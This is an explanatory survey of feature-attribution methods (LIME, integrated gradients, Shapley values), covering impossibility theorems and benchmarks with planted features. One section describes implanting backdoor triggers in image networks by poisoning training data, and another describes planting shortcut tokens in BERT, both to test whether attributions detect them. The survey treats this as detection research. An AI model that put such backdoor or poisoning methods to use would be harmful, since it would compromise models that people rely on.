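For a linear model, the coefficient of a superpixel is the sum, over its pixels, of the model's weight times the change from the replacement value to the actual value. It does not depend on the kernel width. By default, LIME replaces each pixel with the average colour of its superpixel. A model that adds up the brightness of all the pixels would then get a coefficient of zero for every superpixel, because averaging the colours leaves the total brightness unchanged.

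Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, obtain comparable results for documents. One of their models scores 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a long review with all three words and a very wide kernel, their formulas give weights of about 0.7 for "food", 0.2 for each of the other two, and close to zero for the rest. Deleting one word at a time would give all three a weight of zero, since the review would still meet one of the two conditions. LIME detects all three because it deletes words in random combinations.

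Mardaoui and Garreau also study linear models that use TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in a document but rare elsewhere. For these models, LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the model's weight for that word and the word's TF-IDF value. The factor is greater than 1 because LIME deletes some words, which raises the normalised values of those that remain. It is about the same for every word, so LIME ranks the words in the same order as these products. For a more complicated model, though, they found that the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a kernel width near 0.1 and positive above 0.2, which is not far below the default of 0.25.

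### Where LIME and integrated gradients agree

For linear models of images, integrated gradients gives the same formula as LIME if the baseline is LIME's replacement image and the attributions are summed within each superpixel. Garreau and Mardaoui reasoned that the two methods should also roughly agree on other smooth models. They approximated such a model by a linear one, using its average gradients along the straight line between the image and the replacement image. LIME's coefficients for this approximation are exactly the summed integrated gradients of the original model.

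They compared the five superpixels that each method ranked highest on 1,000 small CIFAR-10 pictures and 1,000 larger photographs. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Choosing five out of 60 superpixels at random would give about 0.05.

| Network | Layers | Images | Overlap of top five |
|---|---|---|---|
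| One hidden layer | 1 | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 |
| Small convolutional network | 4 | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 |
| Medium convolutional network | 8 | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 |
| Larger convolutional network | 12 | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | 88 | Photographs | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | 121 | Photographs | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | 159 | Photographs | 0.35 |

An index of 0.35 means that the lists shared two or three of their five superpixels. Agreement weakened as networks got deeper, even on the same CIFAR-10 images, though the change of images may also have contributed to the further drop for the last three networks. The coefficients differed considerably even where the rankings overlapped. Where the methods agree, integrated gradients takes less computation, needing 20 gradients here compared with LIME's 1,000 runs of the model.

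The link requires the model to be close to linear between the image and its replacement. It fails for the cake, and also for a random forest, whose gradients are zero, so integrated gradients attributes nothing to any feature while LIME still returns coefficients. Larger superpixels force the methods to agree more. If a single superpixel covered the whole image, both methods would give it the full difference between the model's scores for the image and its replacement, whatever the model. Agreement between the methods is therefore weak evidence that either is faithful.

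In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove a broader version of this point. Any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b) gives each feature the gradient times its change from the baseline, plus a remainder. If small changes to the model cause only small changes in the attributions, the model's curvature limits the size of that remainder. Methods that meet all these conditions can therefore differ substantially only on curved models, which are the ones people most need help to understand.

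They conclude that these axioms are too restrictive and keep only linearity. Their alternative starts from functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside, like the pieces of a decision tree. One chooses attributions for these functions and adds them up to get attributions for any continuous model. In their two-feature example, a feature's attribution is the average score when that feature keeps its value and the other varies over its whole range. This is close to the first of the two averages in LIME's formula for tables when the kernel is wide and the bin is narrowed to a single value. Their framework allows many other choices, and they do not claim that any one choice is correct for every model.

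## Proofs that attributions cannot settle some questions about a model

A model with one feature, f(x) = 3x − 2x², outputs 1 at the input x = 1 and 0 at the baseline x = 0, so completeness requires an attribution of +1. But the output peaks at x = 0.75, and by x = 1 the slope is −1. Raising x from 1 to 1.1 lowers the output to 0.88. A positive attribution therefore does not imply that increasing the feature will increase the output.

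Every complete method, including integrated gradients and the Shapley value, must return +1 here, and LIME gives essentially the same number if it replaces x with 0. The attribution is correct about the change from 0 to 1, but it doesn't show which way the score moves next. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen in any reasonably flexible class of models, however the attribution is interpreted.

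### A test that can only guess

Bilodeau and colleagues treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. The reader wants to know how the score changes when one feature moves by up to δ in either direction and the others stay fixed. The reader must choose between two answers, such as "it rises" and "it falls", using only the attributions, and may choose at random if necessary.

Specificity is the probability that the reader gives the first answer when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of giving the second answer when that is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models for which the answer is true. Someone who ignores the attributions and tosses a fair coin scores 0.5 on each. Someone who always gives the first answer scores 1 and 0. The theorem is that, for any complete and linear attribution method and any way of reading its output,

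specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so the reader can do no better than these two guessers. Linearity here means only that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both qualify.

The theorem requires two assumptions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question, as a black image or a set of training examples normally does. The class of models must also be rich enough to include functions that behave in either of the two candidate ways near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions, but linear models can't, and a reader can recover a linear model's slope from its attributions.

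The proof fixes the model's behaviour near the input and then changes it further away to give the attribution any desired value. This works because completeness ties the attribution to the score at the baseline, which the reader isn't asking about. The three models below illustrate the construction for x = 1, baseline 0 and δ = 0.2.

| Score for x below 0.8 | Score for x of 0.8 or more | Behaviour near x = 1 | Attribution |
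|---|---|---|---|
| x | x | Rises | 1 |
| 1.25x | 1 | Flat | 1 |
| 1.5x | 2 − x | Falls | 1 |

All three models have the same score at the input and the same attribution, so the reader must respond to all of them the same way. If the reader answers "it falls" with probability p on seeing a 1, sensitivity is at most p and specificity is at most 1 − p, so their sum is at most 1.

Models that behave identically near an input can also get different attributions. A model that equals x from 0.8 upwards but drops to −4 at x = 0 gets an attribution of 5, although it is identical to the first model in the table near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues show that infinitely many such pairs exist for any two local behaviours, so ruling out a few odd models would not solve the problem.

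LIME is not complete in general, so the theorem does not cover it. But a version that replaces x with 0 runs these three models only at 0 and 1, where they agree, so it gives them all the same coefficient. The plain gradient differs between them, with values of 1, 0 and −1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always detect whether the score is sensitive to a feature in a small enough neighbourhood. However, how small the neighbourhood must be depends on the model and cannot be determined from the gradient alone.

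### Changing a feature or catching a spurious one

The theorem applies to two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, where a person wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would get them a better decision. Bilodeau and colleagues compare the model's average score for feature values just above the current one with its average for values just below. The other is finding spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray, where the user has to distinguish a model that ignores the feature from one whose score changes with it by at least some amount ε.

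A feature can have a positive attribution even when increasing it would not raise the score, and it can have an attribution of zero even when the model uses it. For example, for x² − x at x = 1 with baseline 0, the attribution is 0 but the slope at that point is 1.

Ruishan Liu and others drew such a conclusion in a 2021 study, cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, of the rules for who may join a cancer trial. They took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival, a measure of how well the treatment works. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because it assumes features that vary continuously and a rule is either in force or not, but the inference is still unsafe. Suppose each of two rules raises the ratio by 0.1 when used alone, but together they leave it unchanged. Each rule adds 0.1 if it comes first and subtracts 0.1 if it comes second,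 which averages to a Shapley value of zero. Yet when both rules are in force, dropping either one would raise the ratio by 0.1.

Bilodeau and colleagues also consider how often attributions mislead. They take models of the form axⁿ − x at x = 1, with n fixed and a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They use baselines for which the average of xⁿ lies between ½ and 1. They conclude that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for at least a quarter of the models. For example, with n = 2 and baselines of 0.8 and −0.8 in equal numbers, the attribution is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. The signs differ when a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the time.

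The proof of this result assumes that the baselines average zero, but the proposition omits that condition. For n = 2, a single baseline of 0.9 meets all the stated conditions, and the signs then differ for only about 1% of the models.

### Tests on trained networks

Networks trained in practice might cause fewer problems than the ones in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five datasets were tables (on wine, credit, chess, proteins and abalone) and three were image collections. For 20 test examples per network, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the output. This gave them the correct answers to the recourse question and to a version of the spurious-feature question, which asked whether the output varied more than it did for 80% of comparable changes. They measured how well the attributions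 predicted those answers, using 40 cut-offs.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value were close to chance in almost every case. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zero, which was the average of the rescaled data, than with a baseline of each feature's minimum. The plain gradient, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, did much better than chance on some tables. On images, where each pixel was a feature, all the methods were near chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tables can be quite simple, which would make the gradient at one point a better guide to how the network behaves nearby.

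This experiment used a nonstandard version of LIME, which added random noise to the input's values and fitted a ridge regression to 100 noisy copies. It didn't bin values or switch components off, so its coefficients were local slopes, which suit questions about 10% changes. The default software for tables draws rows from across the whole dataset and might have done worse. On images, 100 copies are too few to determine a coefficient for each of the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit, which may explain part of LIME's failure there. However, the gradient did no better, even though it needs no sampling.

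### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then running the model to answer it. For 3x − 2x², running the model at 0.9 and 1.1 gives 1.08 and 0.88, so raising x from 0.9 to 1.1 lowers the output.

To check for a spurious feature, they try n random values of it within the range of interest and report a dependence if any of them changes the score. This never produces a false alarm. If the score can change by at most L per unit of the feature, they calculate the chance of detecting an effect of size ε as

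1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, changes of up to 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, each run has a 40% chance of detecting the effect, so the chance that at least one of five runs detects it is 92%.

The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, the chance of detection per run is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that reliable detection takes roughly 20,000 runs. This estimate can be too low because their formula omits effects at the edge of the range. If the score changes only when all ten pixels are close to their maximum change, the chance per run can be as low as 0.2¹⁰, and a 90% chance of detection takes about 22 million runs. They also prove that no method of querying the model can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. Testing one specific change, such as blanking out the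 watermark, takes only one extra run.

### Correlated features and equally good models

A different problem arises when someone retrains a model and gets another that is just as accurate but relies on different features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, study rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, such as the average size of their Shapley values across a dataset. They define three properties:

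- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the first has the larger attribution in that model.
- A ranking is stable if it is the same for every model, whichever training run produced the model.
- A ranking is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom.

No ranking can have all three properties if, for any two features in a correlated group, the first has the larger attribution in one model and the second has the larger attribution in another. Caraker and colleagues call this condition the Rashomon property, after the "Rashomon effect", statisticians' term for when many different models are equally good.

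To prove this, suppose the two features are an applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say income. A stable ranking must then put income first for every model. But some model gives the debt-to-income ratio the larger attribution, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a proof checker, along with about 300 supporting and related results. The main theorem needs no assumption beyond the Rashomon property. They also found two contradictions in the assumptions they had originally made for other results. Lean can verify that the conclusion follows from the Rashomon property, but not that a particular set of models has that property, and correlation between features doesn't guarantee it. In their simulations, interchangeable features changed places about half the time, while features with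 asymmetric roles never did, even at a correlation of 0.95.

The theorem also uses "faithful" in a narrow sense. A ranking is faithful if it matches the attributions, even if the attributions misrepresent the model. The theorem therefore doesn't show that attributions are wrong about any model. Someone explaining a single deployed model can have a faithful and complete ranking if they accept that retraining may change it.

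Caraker and colleagues prefer to give up completeness. They average the attributions over, say, 25 retrained models, so that interchangeable features get roughly equal scores, and report those features as tied. The average describes the training procedure but may not describe any of the models. If half the models use only income and the other half only the debt ratio, the average gives the two features equal importance, though they aren't equally important in any of the models. For debugging a deployed model, Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting that model's own attributions with a warning that they are unstable.

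They mistakenly describe the earlier theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Integrated gradients has both properties, which is why the theorem applies to it.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the most widely quoted objection to post-hoc explanations, an informal argument that they "must be wrong". If an explanation were completely faithful to what the model computes, it would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation must therefore be inaccurate somewhere. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which cases are wrong can't rely on it.

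Rudin adds that even a surrogate that agrees almost perfectly with the original model can be unfaithful, because it may use different features. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the datasets Rudin has studied, so a surrogate based on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. Defendants would then be told that their race was the reason. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and would use readable models for high-stakes decisions. According to *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), critics have concluded from arguments like this that post-hoc explanations are mere rationalisations that cannot improve users' understanding.

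Rudin's first argument works against an explanation meant to replace the whole model, but an attribution is meant to describe much less. In the cake example, the gradient (1, 0) gives the exact effect of small changes, even though it isn't enough to reconstruct the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case, an explanation that only repeats the model's score. It is perfectly faithful without being the model, but it is useless. An explanation can therefore be faithful and incomplete, but to be useful it has to add information to the prediction.

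*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares explanations to scientific models, which leave things out and still help people understand the world. A readable machine-learning model also simplifies the world, so simplification alone isn't a reason to reject post-hoc explanations. The comparison is fair only if users know what the explanation leaves out, and the paper requires that simplifications be acknowledged and tested. A physicist who ignores friction usually knows when it matters, but someone given a list of LIME coefficients rarely knows where the linear model fails.

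Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a reliable scientific model cannot by itself establish how the modeled phenomenon works. It can suggest hypotheses, which then need support from other evidence.

### How much the proofs rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues measure how well a reader can do in the worst case over a very large class of models. A reader who knows more about the model can learn more from the attribution. For a model with one feature and a distance of 1 between baseline and input, the slope at the input differs from the attribution by at most half the largest absolute value of the second derivative. An attribution of +1 guarantees that the score is rising at the input if the second derivative stays between −2 and 2. The second derivative of 3x − 2x²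 is −4, so there is no such guarantee for that model.

Günther and colleagues develop this idea into a general theory. They compare the set of models that fit the prediction with the smaller set that fits both the prediction and the explanation. The explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs. A gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because a tiny wiggle in the function at the input can produce any gradient there without affecting the predictions elsewhere. It becomes informative if we know limits on the gradient's size and on how fast it changes. Similarly, Shapley values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative if the depth is limited. In the uninformative cases, explanations remain uninformative even when collected for any number of inputs.

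This standard is strict, since an explanation counts as uninformative if it makes some behaviour unlikely without ruling it out. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version to later work.

In the family ax² − x, the usefulness of an attribution depends heavily on what the reader already knows. With baselines of 0.8 and −0.8, the sign of the attribution matches the sign of the slope for 69% of the models. Always answering "it falls" would also be right for 69% of them, so the sign alone is almost no help. A reader who knows the formula can set the attribution equal to 0.36a − 1, solve for a, and work out the slope exactly, but users of a neural network have no such formula.

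The theorem doesn't show that complete methods are bad at dividing up the difference between two scores, and one could also object that they were never meant to predict what happens near the input. But an applicant who wants to know what to change needs such a prediction, as does a developer who wants to know whether a network ignores a watermark, and a complete attribution gives them at best a hint.

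Günther and colleagues accept that explanations are still a useful heuristic for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional false lead does little harm. Ribeiro and colleagues could check LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier against the training data and new web pages. But a rejected loan applicant usually has neither the data nor the model, so cannot check whether the explanation is misleading.

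## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Researchers can check an explanation more easily when they already know which features the model uses. To arrange this, they design the model or its training data themselves, and then score explanations by whether they pick out the right features. The hard part is making sure that the model uses the intended features and no others.

### Readable classifiers and simulated users

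Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models that people can read directly. They trained decision trees and sparse logistic regressions (linear models that output a probability and have few non-zero weights) to classify reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative. No model could use more than ten words in any one review. LIME listed ten words for each test review, and for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews, its lists contained on average over 90% of the words the model used. A greedy method that deletes one word at a time did much worse on the trees, because deleting a single word often left the prediction unchanged.

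This was an easy test for LIME. The components it switched off were the same features the models used, the logistic regression had nearly the same form as LIME's own linear model, and the limit of ten words matched the length of LIME's lists. The test also scored LIME on recall, which doesn't penalise wrong entries. If a tree used four words in a review, a list of those four and six irrelevant ones would score 100%. Recall also ignores the sizes of the coefficients, which can mislead even when the model is linear.

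Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated users deciding whether to trust individual predictions. The researchers marked a random 25% of the features as untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed the classifier's answer. The simulated users saw only the explanation. With LIME, they subtracted the coefficients of the marked features and distrusted the prediction if this changed the linear model's answer. Their judgements matched the classifier's real behaviour better with LIME than with any rival method. This held for all four types of classifier, including a forest of 1,000 trees that used word embeddings and could not be interpreted directly.

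The comparison gave LIME one advantage over the greedy method, which produced no coefficients. The greedy method's users couldn't subtract the contributions of marked features, as LIME's users could, so they had to distrust every prediction whose explanation contained one. But LIME also beat a gradient-based method whose users could subtract these contributions.

### Pasted objects and swapped backgrounds

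Later tests used deep networks. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. They trained one network to classify the object and another to classify the scene, using the same 100,000 images. When the objects were removed, the object network's accuracy fell from 91% to about 10%, the level expected from guessing, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. An attribution method should therefore give the objects much more weight in the first network than in the second.

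Yang and Kim tested integrated gradients but not LIME. The contrast between the two networks was clearest with Grad-CAM, which works from a network's last convolutional layer, and with a method that scores whole concepts instead of pixels. It was less clear with integrated gradients.

In another test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it left the network's output almost unchanged. Integrated gradients highlighted the dog anyway. For most of the methods, including integrated gradients, adding the dog changed the attribution to that region by more than 10% in over 80% of the images. Yang and Kim suggest that methods multiplying the gradient by the input are prone to this because the dog is highly visible in the input.

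The result is a reason to read such maps with caution, but it is weaker evidence that the attributions are wrong. The dog made no difference compared with the scenery it covered, whereas integrated gradients compares it with a baseline. Yang and Kim also kept only the positive attributions, so the map would still have highlighted the dog if positive and negative contributions within it had cancelled out.

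Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted a bug by putting every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then training a network to tell birds from dogs. Given the backgrounds alone, the network classified 97% of them correctly. They compared each method's maps with an ideal map that marked only the background, using an index of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. Integrated gradients scored 0.70 and LIME 0.59. When they weighted the ideal map by the method's own attributions for the background alone, the scores rose to 0.85 and 0.88 respectively. They concluded that both methods could reveal the bug.

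The researchers had less success with wrong labels. After flipping 10% of the training labels, they compared the maps for a mislabelled image with those from a network that had learned the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps were little help in finding mislabelled images. The maps may still have been faithful, since a network can rely on the same parts of an image whichever label it has learned.

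### Making sure the model uses the planted feature

The 97% accuracy shows that the background was enough for the network to classify the images, but not that the network ignored the animals. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a model on the same data and found that it was also highly accurate on the animals alone, so a map that gave some weight to the dog might have been right. They add that cutting the dog out of an image leaves a dog-shaped hole, so the background still shows that there is a dog.

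In one experiment, researchers collected photographs of easily confused bird species and replaced the labels with random ones, so that nothing in the original photograph could predict the label. They then gave every image with a positive label one of five alterations: a watermark, a blurred edge, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour or a stripe of noise. A network that is right more than 95% of the time on such data must be using the alteration.

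They also counted the whole area where the alteration could appear, in images of both classes. A network may recognise the negative class by the absence of a watermark, in which case attribution to the empty corner is correct.

Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, nearly all of the attribution should have fallen inside the altered area, but none of the five methods tested, including LIME, achieved this consistently. The best was a version of SHAP, which on average put 69% of its attribution inside areas that covered 40% of the image. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, who had led the work on LIME, was a co-author of the study.

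LIME did particularly poorly when the watermark was absent. Switching off superpixels can hide a watermark but can't create one. LIME's default of filling a superpixel with its average colour may also cause problems. This removes noise but can't undo a blur, because a patch of one colour is already as blurred as possible.

Zhou and colleagues did not test integrated gradients, but their version of SHAP is closely related to it. Like expected gradients, it averages gradients at points between the input and many other images.

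### Planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested both methods on text. They added invented tokens to film reviews and Wikipedia comments and let the tokens determine the label. In the simplest version, a single token was enough. In the second, that token counted only if another was also present, and in the third, the label depended on the order of two tokens.

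Models trained on the altered data were right almost 100% of the time on new texts containing the shortcut. Models trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in those texts could have predicted the label.

The score was precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut. They counted only the top token for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others. With two tokens, a score of 0.5 can mean that a method always finds the same one and misses the other. The table averages their results over three datasets, for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in order.

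| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder-token baseline | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
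| Size of the plain gradient | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

LIME did well at finding single tokens in both networks and found about three quarters of the tokens in the harder shortcuts. Its precision depended on its settings. For ordered pairs in long film reviews, its precision on BERT was 0.44 with 100 altered copies and 0.70 with 1,000. On short reviews with a token in context, its precision was 0.88 when it replaced words with the token for unknown words and 0.62 when it used BERT's token for hidden words.

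Integrated gradients did about as well as LIME on the LSTM but much worse on BERT. With the all-zero embedding that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended as its baseline, it missed the planted token more than half the time even when there was only one. Its precision on BERT was the same as that of the plain gradient multiplied by the embedding, so integrating along the path did not improve it. Other baselines helped in some cases and hurt in others. One configuration, with the padding token as its baseline, had a precision of 0.10 on ordered pairs in short reviews.

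The size of the plain gradient was the best guide to which features BERT relied on, but a poor guide for the LSTM. The BERT result fits poorly with the saturation argument, which predicts that the gradient will miss features a confident network relies on. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 0.43 and 0.99 is large. Good results on one architecture therefore seem to be weak evidence that a method will work on another.

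### Triggers implanted in image networks

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) implanted trojans, hidden rules that make a network give a chosen answer whenever a trigger appears. They pasted small pictures as triggers into one in every 3,000 training images and changed their labels to the chosen answers. After training, a smiley face anywhere in a photograph made the network answer "bullfrog" 96% of the time.

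They then ran 16 attribution methods on 100 images containing such triggers, using two networks, and measured how closely each map correlated with the trigger's outline. For comparison, they included a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Only occlusion, which covers one area of the image at a time and records the change in score, beat the edge detector consistently. On average, LIME beat it by a modest margin, but integrated gradients did not beat it.

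An earlier version of this comparison measured the average pixel-by-pixel distance between the map and the outline, and all but one of the methods nearly always scored worse than a blank map. A blank map does well on this measure because the trigger covers only 8% of the image, so the map is correct about the other 92% even though it gives the user no information. Correlation is a fairer measure, but a map must still highlight the whole trigger to score well. A map with a few bright pixels on the smiley face would score poorly even though a person might learn all they needed from it. Methods that colour in whole areas, like occlusion and LIME, may therefore have an advantage over those that score each pixel separately.

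### Shortcuts the user does not know about

In the trigger test, every image contained the trigger. A developer looking for an unknown fault may have no such images, or may not know which ones they are. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this situation with hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The shortcuts a model could learn were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, each tied to one class.

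They verified each model's behaviour by adding the shortcut to images that the model had put in other classes. If more than 85% of them switched to the shortcut's class, the model counted as relying on it. Models for which the figure stayed below 10%, for every shortcut and class, served as normal ones. They then made three comparisons, using integrated gradients and three other gradient-based methods but not LIME:

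- On images with the shortcut, do the maps from a faulty model highlight it? They did for the tag and the stripes, but were less reliable for the blur.
- On images without the shortcut, do the maps from a faulty model look different from a normal model's? The difference was too small to alert anyone conclusively.
- On images with the shortcut, do the maps from a normal model leave it alone? Often they did not, so a user could conclude that a sound model was faulty.

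The second result partly reflects a limit of local explanations in general, because even a faithful map of an X-ray can't highlight a tag that isn't there. The false alarms are a more serious problem, since they also undermine the first result. If a map highlights the tag whether or not the model uses it, the highlighting is only weak evidence that the model relies on the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues advise people who suspect a particular visible shortcut to take images that contain it and compute attributions for the class associated with it. Someone who knows this much can also query the model directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Studies with users address the separate question of whether people notice shortcuts in such maps.

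### Training a model to produce better explanations

If an attribution highlights the wrong part of an image, a developer may try to correct the model by penalising such attributions during training. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether this changes what the model relies on or only what its explanations look like.

Researchers pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and trained networks to name the garment. In up to 95% of the images, a shortcut also indicated the correct answer: a coloured patch in the corner, the type of background or a tint over the whole picture. Some training methods penalised gradients outside the garment. Another, called sufficiency, added copies of the images with everything except the garment blanked out.

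They measured behaviour separately from explanations. One measure was accuracy on images with random shortcuts, and another compared accuracy on the garment alone with accuracy on the shortcut alone. Penalising the gradients raised the share of attribution on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average and made the network rely more on the garment, but improved the look of the maps less. It worked best on patches and backgrounds, because blanking out the surroundings removes those shortcuts but not a tint on the garment itself.

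The integrated gradients maps shifted towards the garment much as the plain gradients penalised in training did. LIME's maps improved by a smaller amount and less consistently. A developer who trains on gradients and then checks the result with integrated gradients is therefore using nearly the same measure twice, and should expect a favourable result. LIME is a more independent check, but not necessarily a more accurate one.

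When backgrounds matched the label 95% of the time, sufficiency made the network more accurate and more reliant on the garment. But all six explanation methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, scored lower on a faithfulness test that alters pixels in order of their attribution. Dembinsky and colleagues also point out that a map highlighting the coloured patch can be highly faithful to a network that uses the patch. They tested a small convolutional network and a vision transformer, and left language models to later work.

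### From planted features to natural ones

Yang and Kim acknowledge that a method may do well on pasted objects but fail on ordinary photographs. They argue that the test is still useful because a method that fails an easy case will probably fail harder ones. Casper and colleagues similarly expect real faults to be harder to find than trojans, which networks learn unusually strongly.

One weakness of the argument is that a planted feature can be hard for a method to handle for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the case. For example, LIME's replacement colour cannot remove a blur, but it may be adequate for the beaks and wings that a bird classifier normally uses. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) calls for planted rules that a model verifiably learns, in data that still look natural. These aims conflict because invented tokens and random labels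 make the answer certain by being unlike anything in ordinary data.

Zhou and colleagues made the data more natural by letting some photographs keep their original labels rather than randomizing them all. This made the bird itself informative again. Suppose guessing gives 50% accuracy, the bird alone gives 70%, and the watermark gives 100%. Adding the watermark first raises accuracy by 50 points, and adding it after the bird raises accuracy by 30. Its Shapley value is the average, 40 of the 50 points, so it should get 80% of the attribution.

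But 80% is only a lower limit, because the network might ignore the bird, and it is correct only if we define a fair share by the Shapley value. When all the labels are original, the limit falls to 50%, so a map that gives the watermark 55% of the attribution is as acceptable as one that gives it 95%.

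## Experiments that remove or change features

Tests with planted features need a model built for the purpose. For an ordinary model, researchers often alter the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the model's score changes. If the score hardly changes, those features are probably the wrong ones. A large change is harder to interpret, because the altered input may be unlike the model's training data, which can itself change the score.

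### Deletion, insertion and selected features

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined two widely used tests for images. The deletion test blanks out pixels from the highest-ranked to the lowest and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy and restores the pixels in the same order. The score for each test is the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels changed. A good explanation has a small deletion area, because the probability drops early, and a large insertion area, because it rises early.

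The same tests work on text. Suppose a classifier gives a short review a 0.9 probability of being positive, and the review contains the words "the", "film", "brilliant" and "moving". Removing "brilliant" lowers the probability to 0.7, removing "moving" lowers it to 0.8, and removing both lowers it to 0.5. Removing "the" or "film" makes no difference. Ranking A orders the words "brilliant", "moving", "film", "the", and ranking B reverses that order.

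| Test and ranking | Start | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Deletion, B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Insertion, A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Insertion, B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.60 |

Ranking A wins both tests, as it should. However, *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) points out that the areas depend only on the order of the features. An explanation that gave "brilliant" 100 and "moving" 1 would score the same as one that gave them 3 and 2. These tests therefore can't detect the misleading coefficient sizes that LIME produces even for some linear models.

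Comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply to a selection of features instead of a full ranking. Comprehensiveness measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls when the selected features are deleted, and sufficiency measures how far it falls when only those features are kept. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, adopted both as measures of faithfulness.

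In the film review, selecting "brilliant" and "moving" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.4 and a sufficiency of 0, the best possible values here. Selecting only "brilliant" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.2 and a sufficiency of 0.1. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim these were the best measures, and they called how to measure faithfulness an open question.

### Why a fall in the score may mean little

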